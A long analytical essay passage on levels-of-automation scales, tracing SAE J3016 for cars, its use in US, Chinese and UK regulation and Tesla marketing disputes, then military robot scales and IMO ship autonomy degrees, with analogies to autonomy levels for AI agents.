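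The question about the operating domain differs from the other four, which are about who does the work. SAE International acknowledges that the operating domain and the division of work are independent, and that it combined them in one scale for simplicity. As a result, a higher level can be easier to build than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 system for open roads and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE therefore asks people to state the operating domain with the level, except at Levels 0 and 5. This is in effect a profile with two entries, although the level is much easier to quote than the operating domain.

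### What a level applies to

The levels describe individual driving features rather than whole cars. One car could have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. At any moment, the car operates at the level of the feature in use, much as a coding agent's level depends on its settings.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. In SAE's view, no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. A Level 5 system doesn't drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it can't handle. Under J3016, a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the one who is supposed to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it during road tests.

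This rule makes sense because people need to know their role before they set off, and they couldn't if the level changed after every failure. But it also means that a buyer or regulator can't confirm a level just by watching the car, and has to rely partly on what the manufacturer knows about the design. Reavis's scale for agents has a similar gap.

SAE describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning they are labels and not ranks. Level 4 isn't meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 2, and manufacturers needn't introduce the levels in order. SAE doesn't allow fractions such as 2.5, because they would blur the division of roles. J3016 imposes no requirements, so a feature that fails to meet the definition of Level 4 isn't "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason.

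The levels rank how much of the driving a system takes over, though not how good the system is, so the claim that they aren't ordinal is only partly convincing. From Level 0 to Level 4, each step gives the system more of the driving, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can drive. SAE itself lists a "step-wise progression" among its additions to the BASt levels. A reader who sees the numbers 0 to 5 could easily mistake them for a ranking of quality.

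J3016 also avoids the word "autonomous". SAE objects that many people use it for any automated car, including cars that depend on outside communications, and that in law autonomy means self-government. J3016 nevertheless grades something close to autonomy in the sense of operating without human involvement, at least within the task of driving.

### The committee and the cars of 2014

BASt's report names 15 members of its project group, including the people who wrote its legal assessments. J3016 credits committees but no individuals. SAE's On-Road Automated Driving committee was responsible for it and had a task force for the definitions. SAE's experts take part as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, though an employer may still influence an engineer's views.

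Barbara Wendling, a senior researcher at Quantitative Scientific Solutions, was the chair in 2021, according to an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). By then SAE was working with an ISO group on intelligent transport systems. SAE International's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation Refined for Clarity and International Audience* reports that people from nine countries contributed to that year's edition.

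When J3016 first came out, hardly any cars that fit its upper levels existed. There seems to be no public count of the test cars in use at the time. But eight months earlier, NHTSA had written in a policy statement that it knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver in the driver's seat, ready to take control. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release about that policy gave Google's car as an example of NHTSA's Level 3.

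SAE's 2014 edition gave complete definitions only for Levels 3 to 5, which covered future systems. It described the lower levels as points of reference, although drivers could already buy cars with some of them.

Those definitions have survived, probably because they describe who does what, not particular sensors or software. BASt's fictional motorway pilot and a 2026 robotaxi share little technology, but both can stop safely if nobody takes over. Zheng and colleagues would base levels for agents on observable behavior as well as authority. J3016 relies mainly on authority, because an observer can't reliably tell a feature's level from its behavior.

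### What the revisions changed

The 2016, 2018, 2021 and 2026 editions of SAE International's *J3016* all kept six levels. The 2016 edition also expressly kept the original names, numbers and functional distinctions. Most changes were to the text around the levels.

| Edition | Pages | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | About a third of the 2018 length | Six levels, with complete definitions only for Levels 3 to 5 |
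| September 2016 | 30 | Clearer distinctions among Levels 0 to 2; "operational design domain" in place of "driving mode" |
| June 2018 | 35 | New terms, a few corrections and more explanation of misunderstood concepts |
| April 2021 | 41 | Joint work with ISO; a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4; terms for remote support |
| September 2026 | 52 | New plain-language descriptions of the levels |

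The 2021 edition has a technically equivalent ISO counterpart, PAS 22736. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) needs less agreement than a full International Standard.

Some revisions changed which vehicles a level could include. Before 2021, J3016 recognized vehicles designed to run without a driver on board only at Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition also allowed them at Level 3, provided that a remote person is ready to take over. Someone using an older edition could therefore have a different idea of what Level 3 includes.

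The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is meant to make the levels easier to understand. In 2021, Level 3 was "Conditional Driving Automation", a name from which drivers could learn very little about their own role. In the new description, the system drives under defined conditions, and a person has to drive after an alert or an obvious malfunction. SAE warns that these descriptions aren't the definitions, and that the document, J3016, isn't a safety standard.

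*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes a document that improved as the field learned. J3016 began with technical terms, then covered the roles of people, and later included fleets and remote assistance centers. SAE published this history, so it is likely to be sympathetic. A more critical essay in Technology and Society points out that J3016 tripled in length by 2018 and became increasingly technical, while the structure of the levels hardly changed.

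Both accounts are consistent with the committee finding it much easier to add explanations than to change the levels. BASt has been freer to start again, and in 2021 it introduced a new scheme with only three categories, as the legal researcher Max Tauschhuber explains in the Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*. The first category covers systems that the driver has to monitor constantly, so it seems to combine SAE's Levels 1 and 2. If SAE merged those two levels and renumbered the rest, taxis now classed as Level 4 would become Level 3.

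## Driving automation: what the six levels did in law, marketing and use

SAE wrote J3016 as a vocabulary. Regulators then attached duties to some of its levels, and carmakers used the numbers to sell cars. The levels have been useful in law, mostly because of the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, but they have also given companies some room to avoid regulation and confuse buyers.

### Common terms and China's parallel scale

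Before China had its own scale, carmakers there described their systems in many different ways, and CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022) considered many of the descriptions misleading. People in China already widely accepted SAE's levels, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent misleading descriptions. The national standard, GB/T 40429-2021, took effect on March 1, 2022. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, broadly match SAE's.

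The Chinese drafters used J3016 as their reference. According to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, their draft added requirements for reducing risk and for monitoring whether the driver can take over.

GB/T 40429-2021, which set China's driving automation levels, is a recommended standard that companies don't have to follow. In July 2026 China issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of AI models, explains that these systems must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. China fixed the levels about five years before it issued binding safety rules for Levels 3 and 4, which gave regulators time to see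 what the cars could do.

Common terms have also helped governments work together. In November 2026 the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia jointly proposed further work on two UN instruments for automated driving. The guidance for those instruments discusses the "dynamic driving task", J3016's term for the work of driving. Without J3016, governments would have had to agree on such terms before they could negotiate.

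### Crash reports in the United States

In the United States, a system's level helps determine which crashes a company has to report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes on public roads in which the system was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The order takes its definitions of Levels 1 to 5 from the April 2021 edition of J3016. It groups Levels 3, 4 and 5 into a single class, "automated driving systems". Companies have more duties under the order for this class than for Level 2 systems, and none for Levels 0 and 1.

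| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

If a Level 2 car hits a wall and needs a tow truck, but nobody is hurt and no air bag goes off, its maker doesn't have to report the crash. A robotaxi company must report the same crash within five days. A company that doesn't comply can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

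The 2025 amendment eased some duties but kept the order's basic structure. There had been speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years.

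J3016 saved NHTSA from writing and defending its own boundary, which it had tried to do in 2013. But the agency found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. They made these mistakes even though they presumably knew their own products well and the line between Levels 2 and 3 is the most important one on the scale. Developers of AI agents would probably make at least as many mistakes, since a user can change an agent's level in the settings.

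### What drivers think the names mean

Most evidence of confusion among drivers concerns product names. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers for *What's in a name?* (2020). He gave them the names of Level 2 systems without mentioning the carmakers or explaining what the systems did. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six percent thought it would be all right to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

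These people were guessing from a name. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), also at the Institute, instead surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

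Super Cruise was linked to the most overconfidence in the later study, although "Autopilot" had misled more people in the earlier survey. One likely reason is that Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so a product's design can encourage overconfidence even if its name doesn't. Neither study asked people what "Level 2" meant, so both are weak evidence against SAE's numbered levels.

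Misunderstandings like these can be dangerous. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. The agency criticized Tesla's weak checks on driver attention and said the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much.

### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

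Carmakers have also altered the level numbers. Mercedes-Benz sells MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can change lanes and handle complex city traffic, as what WardsAuto calls a "so-called Level 2++" system. SAE's J3016 doesn't allow intermediate levels such as 2+ or 2++.

Under J3016, a 2++ car is at Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road at all times, just as in a car that only stays in its lane and keeps its distance on the highway. The plus signs may lead a buyer to think that the driver's job is almost over. They also have no agreed definition, so it would be hard to prove that a carmaker had used them falsely. A false claim to Level 3 is easier to challenge. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that guidance on AI disputes, issued by China's Supreme People's Court in September 2026, provides remedies for misleading statements about a car's level of automation.

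Level 2 covers such a wide range of products that carmakers do have a reason to want another label. The two cars in this example differ enormously in what they can do, but J3016 gives them the same level because their drivers have the same duties. A scale for AI agents based on human involvement would have the same problem. An agent that drafts one email for approval and an agent that prepares a corporate takeover for approval could both be at Level 1, and the seller of the second would want to advertise the difference.

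### Design intent and Tesla

Because J3016 grades a feature by what its maker designed it to do, a company can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by requiring supervision. Tesla has done this with Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and makes turns on city streets. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles applied to Levels 3 to 5, as defined in the 2016 edition of J3016. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, Tesla wrote that even the final release of its city-driving feature would be Level 2. Its customers could therefore use early versions on public roads without the permits and reports that California required for autonomous test vehicles.

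Tesla's advertising gave a different impression. From May 2021, its marketing described a system designed to make short and long trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Taken literally, that describes a system designed to operate well above Level 2. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022) that regulators should treat the early versions as prototypes of a more automated system. If Tesla did intend to build such a system, J3016 and NHTSA's crash-reporting order would both support this argument, since both classify a prototype by its intended final design. But a regulator still has to determine what the company intends, and the company has most of the evidence.

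The DMV challenged the advertising instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla argued that the agency had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and had implicitly approved both. Tesla also invoked its right to free speech. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.

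In December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

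Tesla is still contesting the decision. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that the company objects to being portrayed as a fraud. In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla calls the "false advertiser" label wrongful and baseless, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

Car buyers have had less success. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court saw no proof that all of them had read the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports. The ruling didn't decide whether the statement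 was false. The buyers have asked the full court to review the ruling, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

Because the levels are based on design intent, Tesla was able to avoid California's testing rules. But the agreed distinction between driver assistance and automated driving also made it easier for the state to explain why Tesla's product names were misleading.

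### Level 3 on paper and on the road

Level 3, at which the driver can look away but has to take over when asked, has attracted more criticism than any other level. *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* (2019), by Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, objects that the definition relies on the driver to respond properly and doesn't say what must happen if the driver fails to. The paper examines ways to improve the definition, including having the system act when the driver doesn't.

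Drivers vary a lot in how quickly they take back control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to do so when there was no emergency. The participants took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly half a mile in 26 seconds.

Defenders of J3016 can reply that it is a taxonomy and leaves safety requirements to regulators, who have dealt with this problem. The UN regulation under which Germany approved the first Mercedes Level 3 system requires the car to stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. China's new mandatory standard requires a Level 3 system to monitor whether its user can take over. Inagaki and Sheridan were right about the gap in the definition, but a company couldn't use it to sell an unsafe car where these rules apply.

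Level 3 has done badly in the market for other reasons. Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, won German approval in late 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. In the United States it worked only in heavy highway traffic, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and on roads mapped in detail. German buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for it, and Americans paid $2,500 a year, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

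Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the S-Class it introduced in January 2026. InsideEVs described Drive Pilot as the only Level 3-certified system in the United States so far. The company first told WardsAuto that it was working on a faster Level 3 system, for speeds up to 81 mph. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking about skipping Level 3 and going straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030.

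BMW has also left its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (TechInsights, 2026) names Stellantis as another company that has stopped or frozen its program, and gives high costs, liability and limited demand as the reasons. Once the car is responsible for the driving, its maker is much more likely to be liable for a crash.

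China is the main exception. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. Beijing Review's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) notes that the Changan car can drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing. Neither car may change lanes by itself, according to Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. TechInsights regards these as regulated trials rather than commercial launches.

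The committee defined Level 3 before anyone could buy such a car, and twelve years later these cars are still a marginal product. Even so, a clear description of Level 3 may have been useful in helping carmakers and regulators see what was unattractive about it. But anyone who read the scale as a development plan would have expected Level 3 cars to become common before Level 4 taxis did.

### Critics of the whole scale and their alternatives

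In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Technology and Society, 2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argue more broadly that the levels suggest a single path towards a car that needs nobody. They add that the levels' focus on the driver and the vehicle draws attention away from what the vehicle needs from the world around it, such as suitable roads, good maps and people who help remotely.

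Mercedes's change of plan supports the first part of this criticism. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* calls the retreat from Level 3 both a step backward and progress, since driver assistance is taking on more tasks. A Level 2++ Mercedes can drive across a city under supervision, whereas the Level 3 version could drive only in certain traffic jams. Someone who knew only the level numbers would probably expect the Level 3 car to be more useful. Following SAE's advice to state the operating domain along with the level would prevent this error, but advertisements and headlines usually give only the level.

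Koopman has proposed four modes for the public, named after what the person has to do:

- In an assistive mode, the person drives with some help.
- In a supervised mode, the car drives and the person watches the road.
- In an automated mode, the person can look away but may have to take over.
- In an autonomous mode, no human driver is needed.

These names are easier to understand than numbers, and "supervised" makes it clear that the driver must stay alert. The modes also combine SAE's Levels 4 and 5. But they wouldn't have settled the Tesla dispute, because someone would still have to decide whether a car that requires supervision is a finished product or a prototype of something else.

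Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who helped write J3016, has defended a modest reading of its levels. In a summary published at Stanford, he calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". On this reading, the levels describe who is supposed to do what, and critics are wrong to expect them to measure safety or usefulness. A "Level 2+" label would then be a misuse of J3016 rather than a flaw in it.

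This defense works well against complaints about marketing. It is less convincing on legal questions, because California and NHTSA wrote the levels into law, along with the rule on design intent. Although a committee can't control how others use its categories, it can foresee that regulators will probably adopt a scale once it is widely known. The committees now drafting levels for AI agents have even more reason to expect this, with J3016 as a precedent.

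### The United Kingdom's self-driving test

The United Kingdom decided against putting SAE levels into its main law on self-driving cars. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, argued in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) for a clear legal line between features that help a driver and features that drive. An SAE level alone couldn't provide that line, because it describes the role the manufacturer has assigned to the person without showing that the assignment is safe. The Commissions wanted a regulator to decide whether it is safe.

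The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this plan. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act therefore requires capability as well as design intent, whereas J3016 considers only design intent.

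If the vehicle is authorized and driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". They must be fit to drive and must take over after a proper warning, but generally can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives. If they don't respond to the warning, the vehicle must be able to deal with the situation safely. The Act therefore closes the gap that Inagaki and Sheridan found in Level 3. It also allows features that need no user-in-charge, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey.

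Neither the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 nor the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns liability by numbered level. Under the 2018 Act, liability depends on whether the car was driving itself when the accident happened, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. Under the 2024 Act, it depends on whether the vehicle was authorized and the feature was engaged. Like some other sources, Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), which proposes a similar approach for AI agents, incorrectly states that both Acts "use a classification scheme based on levels of autonomy".

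Suppose an authorized car runs a red light while driving itself and injures a cyclist. The user-in-charge isn't prosecuted for running the light. The regulator can fine the company responsible for the system or withdraw the authorization. The car's insurer pays the cyclist and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, perhaps the manufacturer. All of this applies whether an engineer would classify the car as Level 3 or Level 4.

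Interface is right that responsibility shifts when the car takes over the driving, but it shifts once, at a legal threshold, rather than increasing gradually from level to level. Interface also suggests that manufacturers become directly liable for driving offenses, whereas the Act relies mostly on regulatory penalties.

Under the UK approach, a company could still avoid authorization in the way that Tesla avoided California's testing rules, because a car that the driver has to monitor isn't traveling autonomously under the Act, however capable it is. The Act separately makes it an offense to use restricted terms to promote vehicles that aren't authorized, or to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Nobody knows yet how well this will work. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of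 2027.

China may end up with a similar legal threshold even though it has an official six-level scale. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the draft traffic law of August 2026 defines an automated vehicle as one that can do all of the driving in the conditions it was designed for. If the vehicle broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would deal with the violation. A car with only driver assistance would fall under the ordinary rules. The American reporting order also groups Levels 3 to 5 together. For all three governments, the main legal question is whether a person has to supervise the driving, so one boundary is enough.

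### Harms from the levels and harms from marketing

If SAE had never published J3016, Tesla would probably still have called its system "Autopilot", a word it took from aviation. Drivers in Teoh's survey would have drawn the same conclusions from the name, and drivers who trusted the system too much would have faced the same risks. The levels can't explain these harms, which are the most serious in this history. SAE was never likely to prevent them by countering advertising with a technical document that few drivers ever read.

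Carmakers wanted to advertise better driver assistance and would have invented some way to do so even without J3016. They based the "2+" labels on the standard's Level 2, which made a marketing term look like a technical grade. The effect on safety is uncertain because it depends on how many buyers misread the label and then stop watching the road.

The categories contributed much more to the testing loophole. California had used J3016 to decide which companies needed a permit, so categories meant for describing features also determined who had to follow the law. The state could have prevented the loophole by adding its own test, such as requiring a permit for any unfinished system that drives on city streets, whatever its level. Regulators who adopt levels for AI agents could also add their own tests, for example by requiring logs and spending limits for any agent that can move large sums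 of money, even when the developer describes it as supervised.

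## Military robots and ships: scales written for machines still in development

Engineers numbered levels of automation decades before SAE did so for cars. The US military tried several scales for its robots, and in 2012 its advisers told it to stop using them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four "degrees of autonomy" to study how the law would apply to autonomous ships, but left them out of the safety code it adopted in 2026.

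### Ten levels for an undersea robot

The best-known early scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance. Signals to an untethered machine under water are slow and carry little information, so the operator can't steer every movement and the machine has to do some of the work alone.

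Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. At Level 1 the person makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. At Levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or picks one, but the person still acts. At Level 5, "computer selects action and implements it if human approves". At Level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at Level 7 it "does whole job and necessarily tells human what it did". At Level 8 it reports only when asked, and at Level 9 it decides whether to report. At Level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

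The middle of this scale fits AI agents well. A coding agent that waits for approval before it deletes a file is at Level 5. If it announces the deletion and gives the user ten seconds to object, it is at Level 6, and if it deletes the file and then tells the user, it is at Level 7. But the steps are very unequal. Moving from Level 5 to Level 6 means that a user who looks away loses the file, whereas moving from Level 7 to Level 8 changes only the reporting.

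The scale also covers only one decision at a time. Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. A drone might collect and analyze images without help while a person makes every decision about what to do next.

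In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of levels to factory automation in the 1950s and describe a single hierarchy as still the dominant way to think about autonomous systems. They credit it with helping people compare systems and plan development, although they prefer a profile with eight dimensions.

### The Air Force's levels and ALFUS

In 2002 Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented the Autonomous Control Levels in *Metrics, Schmetrics!*, a paper on measuring the autonomy of uncrewed aircraft. A remotely piloted aircraft is at Level 0. At Level 1 it flies a mission people planned in advance, and by Level 4 it can adapt to faults and unexpected events. At Levels 5 and 6 several aircraft coordinate and then cooperate in real time. Levels 7 to 10 require a growing understanding of the whole battle, and Level 10 is full autonomy.

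Nobody had built aircraft for the top of Clough's scale in 2002, but the scale still suited a research laboratory, which needed a way to set goals and measure progress towards them. However, the levels mostly grade capability, so an aircraft that could join a swarm but had to ask a person before every maneuver would rank high despite having little autonomy. The scale also assumes that progress leads from single aircraft to groups, so a lone aircraft that patrolled for a month with nobody watching would be hard to place.

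NIST led a broader effort, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which began in 2003 and covered robots on land, at sea and in the air. It scores a robot on three axes:

- Mission complexity depends on such things as how many subtasks the mission has and how much the robot must coordinate with others.
- Environmental complexity depends on the terrain, obstacles, weather and other conditions.
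- Human independence depends on how often the robot needs a person and how much work it leaves to that person.

ALFUS separates how much help a robot needs from how hard its job is. A robot vacuum cleaner needs almost no help with its easy job, while a robot that searches a collapsed building may need constant help with a very hard one.

Combining the three scores into one number can hide large differences between robots. If the vacuum cleaner scores 1 for its mission, 2 for its environment and 9 for independence, and the search robot scores 5, 6 and 1, both average 4, although they have hardly anything in common. Different weights would separate them, but the ranking would then depend on the weights, and a fire department and a bomb squad might reasonably choose different ones.

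In 2011 the Pentagon's roadmap for uncrewed systems used another scale, with four levels from "human operated" to "fully autonomous". None of these scales had become standard when the Pentagon's advisers studied the issue.

### The Defense Science Board's advice to drop levels

FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reports that the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, thought the military was underusing autonomous systems and should use them more aggressively. The Board defined autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that makes a particular action automatic or "self-governing" within programmed limits. This definition treats autonomy as a property of a machine's function and addresses human involvement only indirectly.

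The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concluded that autonomy levels were hindering good design. The levels directed attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator worked together. They also implied that one level could describe a whole vehicle for an entire mission, when in practice a machine performs several functions at once and may share each with people differently.

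A surveillance drone might keep itself stable without telling anyone, propose a new route and wait for approval, and leave the camera entirely to a person. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, those functions would be at about Levels 8, 5 and 1. An engineer could not learn from the average of those levels what the operator needs to see on the screen, or what happens if a route request arrives while the operator is busy with the camera.

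In slides about the study, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists the framework's three parts as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine system trade spaces. The first covers who is in charge of what, since a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission commander need different things from the same drone. The second covers how the division of work changes between takeoff and landing. The third requires designers to state their trade-offs, such as giving up an operator's familiarity with the controls for a smaller crew.

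This framework is more useful than a level for designing a drone but less useful for buying one, because it produces a long description, and two long descriptions are harder to compare than two numbers. The Board was mainly concerned with design, so its verdict doesn't settle whether levels can help buyers, insurers or regulators.

The Pentagon took the advice, at least in its research planning. Jon Bornstein led its Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinated research across the armed services. In *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, Bornstein (2015) presented the Board's definition and three-part framework to industry as the starting point. The roadmap divided research by subject, with areas for machine perception, interaction with people, teams of machines and testing. It's less clear how much this changed what the Pentagon asked for in contracts.

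Weapons policy also did without numbered levels. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 separates autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. The directive doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but subjects their development to a much more rigorous review, according to a later Board study reported in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016). It classifies weapons mainly by one function, the choice of targets, regardless of how well they can fly or navigate. The directive came out only months after the Board's earlier study, so the Board probably deserves little credit for this approach.

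### Do levels predict how people perform?

A scale that is bad for design could still be worth having if it predicted something important, such as how well people cope when a machine fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for such effects in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared people working with different amounts of automation. They ranked the conditions by degree of automation, which rose when the computer did more at one stage of a task or took over later stages, and checked how the results changed with rank.

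With more automation, people did better as long as the automation worked, and their workload tended to fall, though less consistently. When it failed, they did worse. They also had a poorer understanding of what was going on. These problems were most likely to appear when the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. In software, this is the move from a code checker that lists possible bugs to an agent that chooses the fix.

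This supports using levels in one respect, because the order of the conditions predicted something. But the most important result again concerned a single boundary. The analysis also compared conditions within each experiment, so it doesn't show that "Level 4" has the same effect in a cockpit as in a control room.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues had already criticized levels on other grounds in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Two of the myths they reject are that autonomy has only one dimension and that levels are a useful scientific basis for planning autonomous systems. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, like ExxonMobil's data agent, which could technically do more alone than the company permits. They also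 object to treating a machine as a simple substitute for a person, because automating one task usually changes the tasks that remain.

In *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that models built on levels had helped people design real systems, and suggested that researchers might have to give them up. Mica Endsley replied in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that the level of automation is still one of the important choices a designer makes, along with others such as the interface.

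Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the trade-off directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They didn't find the pattern that Onnasch and colleagues had reported. In a reply the same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the effect was absent but said the experiment was "no proper test" of it.

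The failure to find an effect in one complicated simulator is a good reason to be careful about applying laboratory results to trained professionals, though it doesn't outweigh 18 experiments. Neither side's evidence supports giving a whole machine one level. The experiments that favor levels vary the automation of one task and hold the rest constant, and a product label can't isolate a task in this way.

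### The four degrees for ships

Shipping law was written for ships with people on board. The international collision regulations, for example, require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to keep one. The technical rules of the classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, were also written for crewed ships. In 2017 their international association, IACS, found that 191 of its resolutions required people on board, according to its *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) (Revision 4)* (2026).

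In 2018 IMO began reviewing its treaties to see which of them would obstruct autonomous ships. It drew up four degrees of autonomy for this review:

| Degree | Who controls the ship | Seafarers on board? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seafarers, with some automated operations and decision support | Yes |
| 2 | People at another location | Yes |
| 3 | People at another location | No |
| 4 | The ship's own operating system | Not specified |

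IMO (2018) listed the degrees as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a single voyage. The degrees combine two separate variables, who controls the ship and whether anyone is aboard, although they are numbered 1 to 4 like a ranking. Moving from Degree 2 to Degree 3 changes only whether anyone is aboard.

A Degree 1 ship could have more autonomy than a Degree 3 ship. The Degree 3 ship could have hardly any automation, with a person ashore steering it by radio the whole way. The Degree 1 ship could have software that keeps it clear of other vessels for hours while the crew stand ready to take over.

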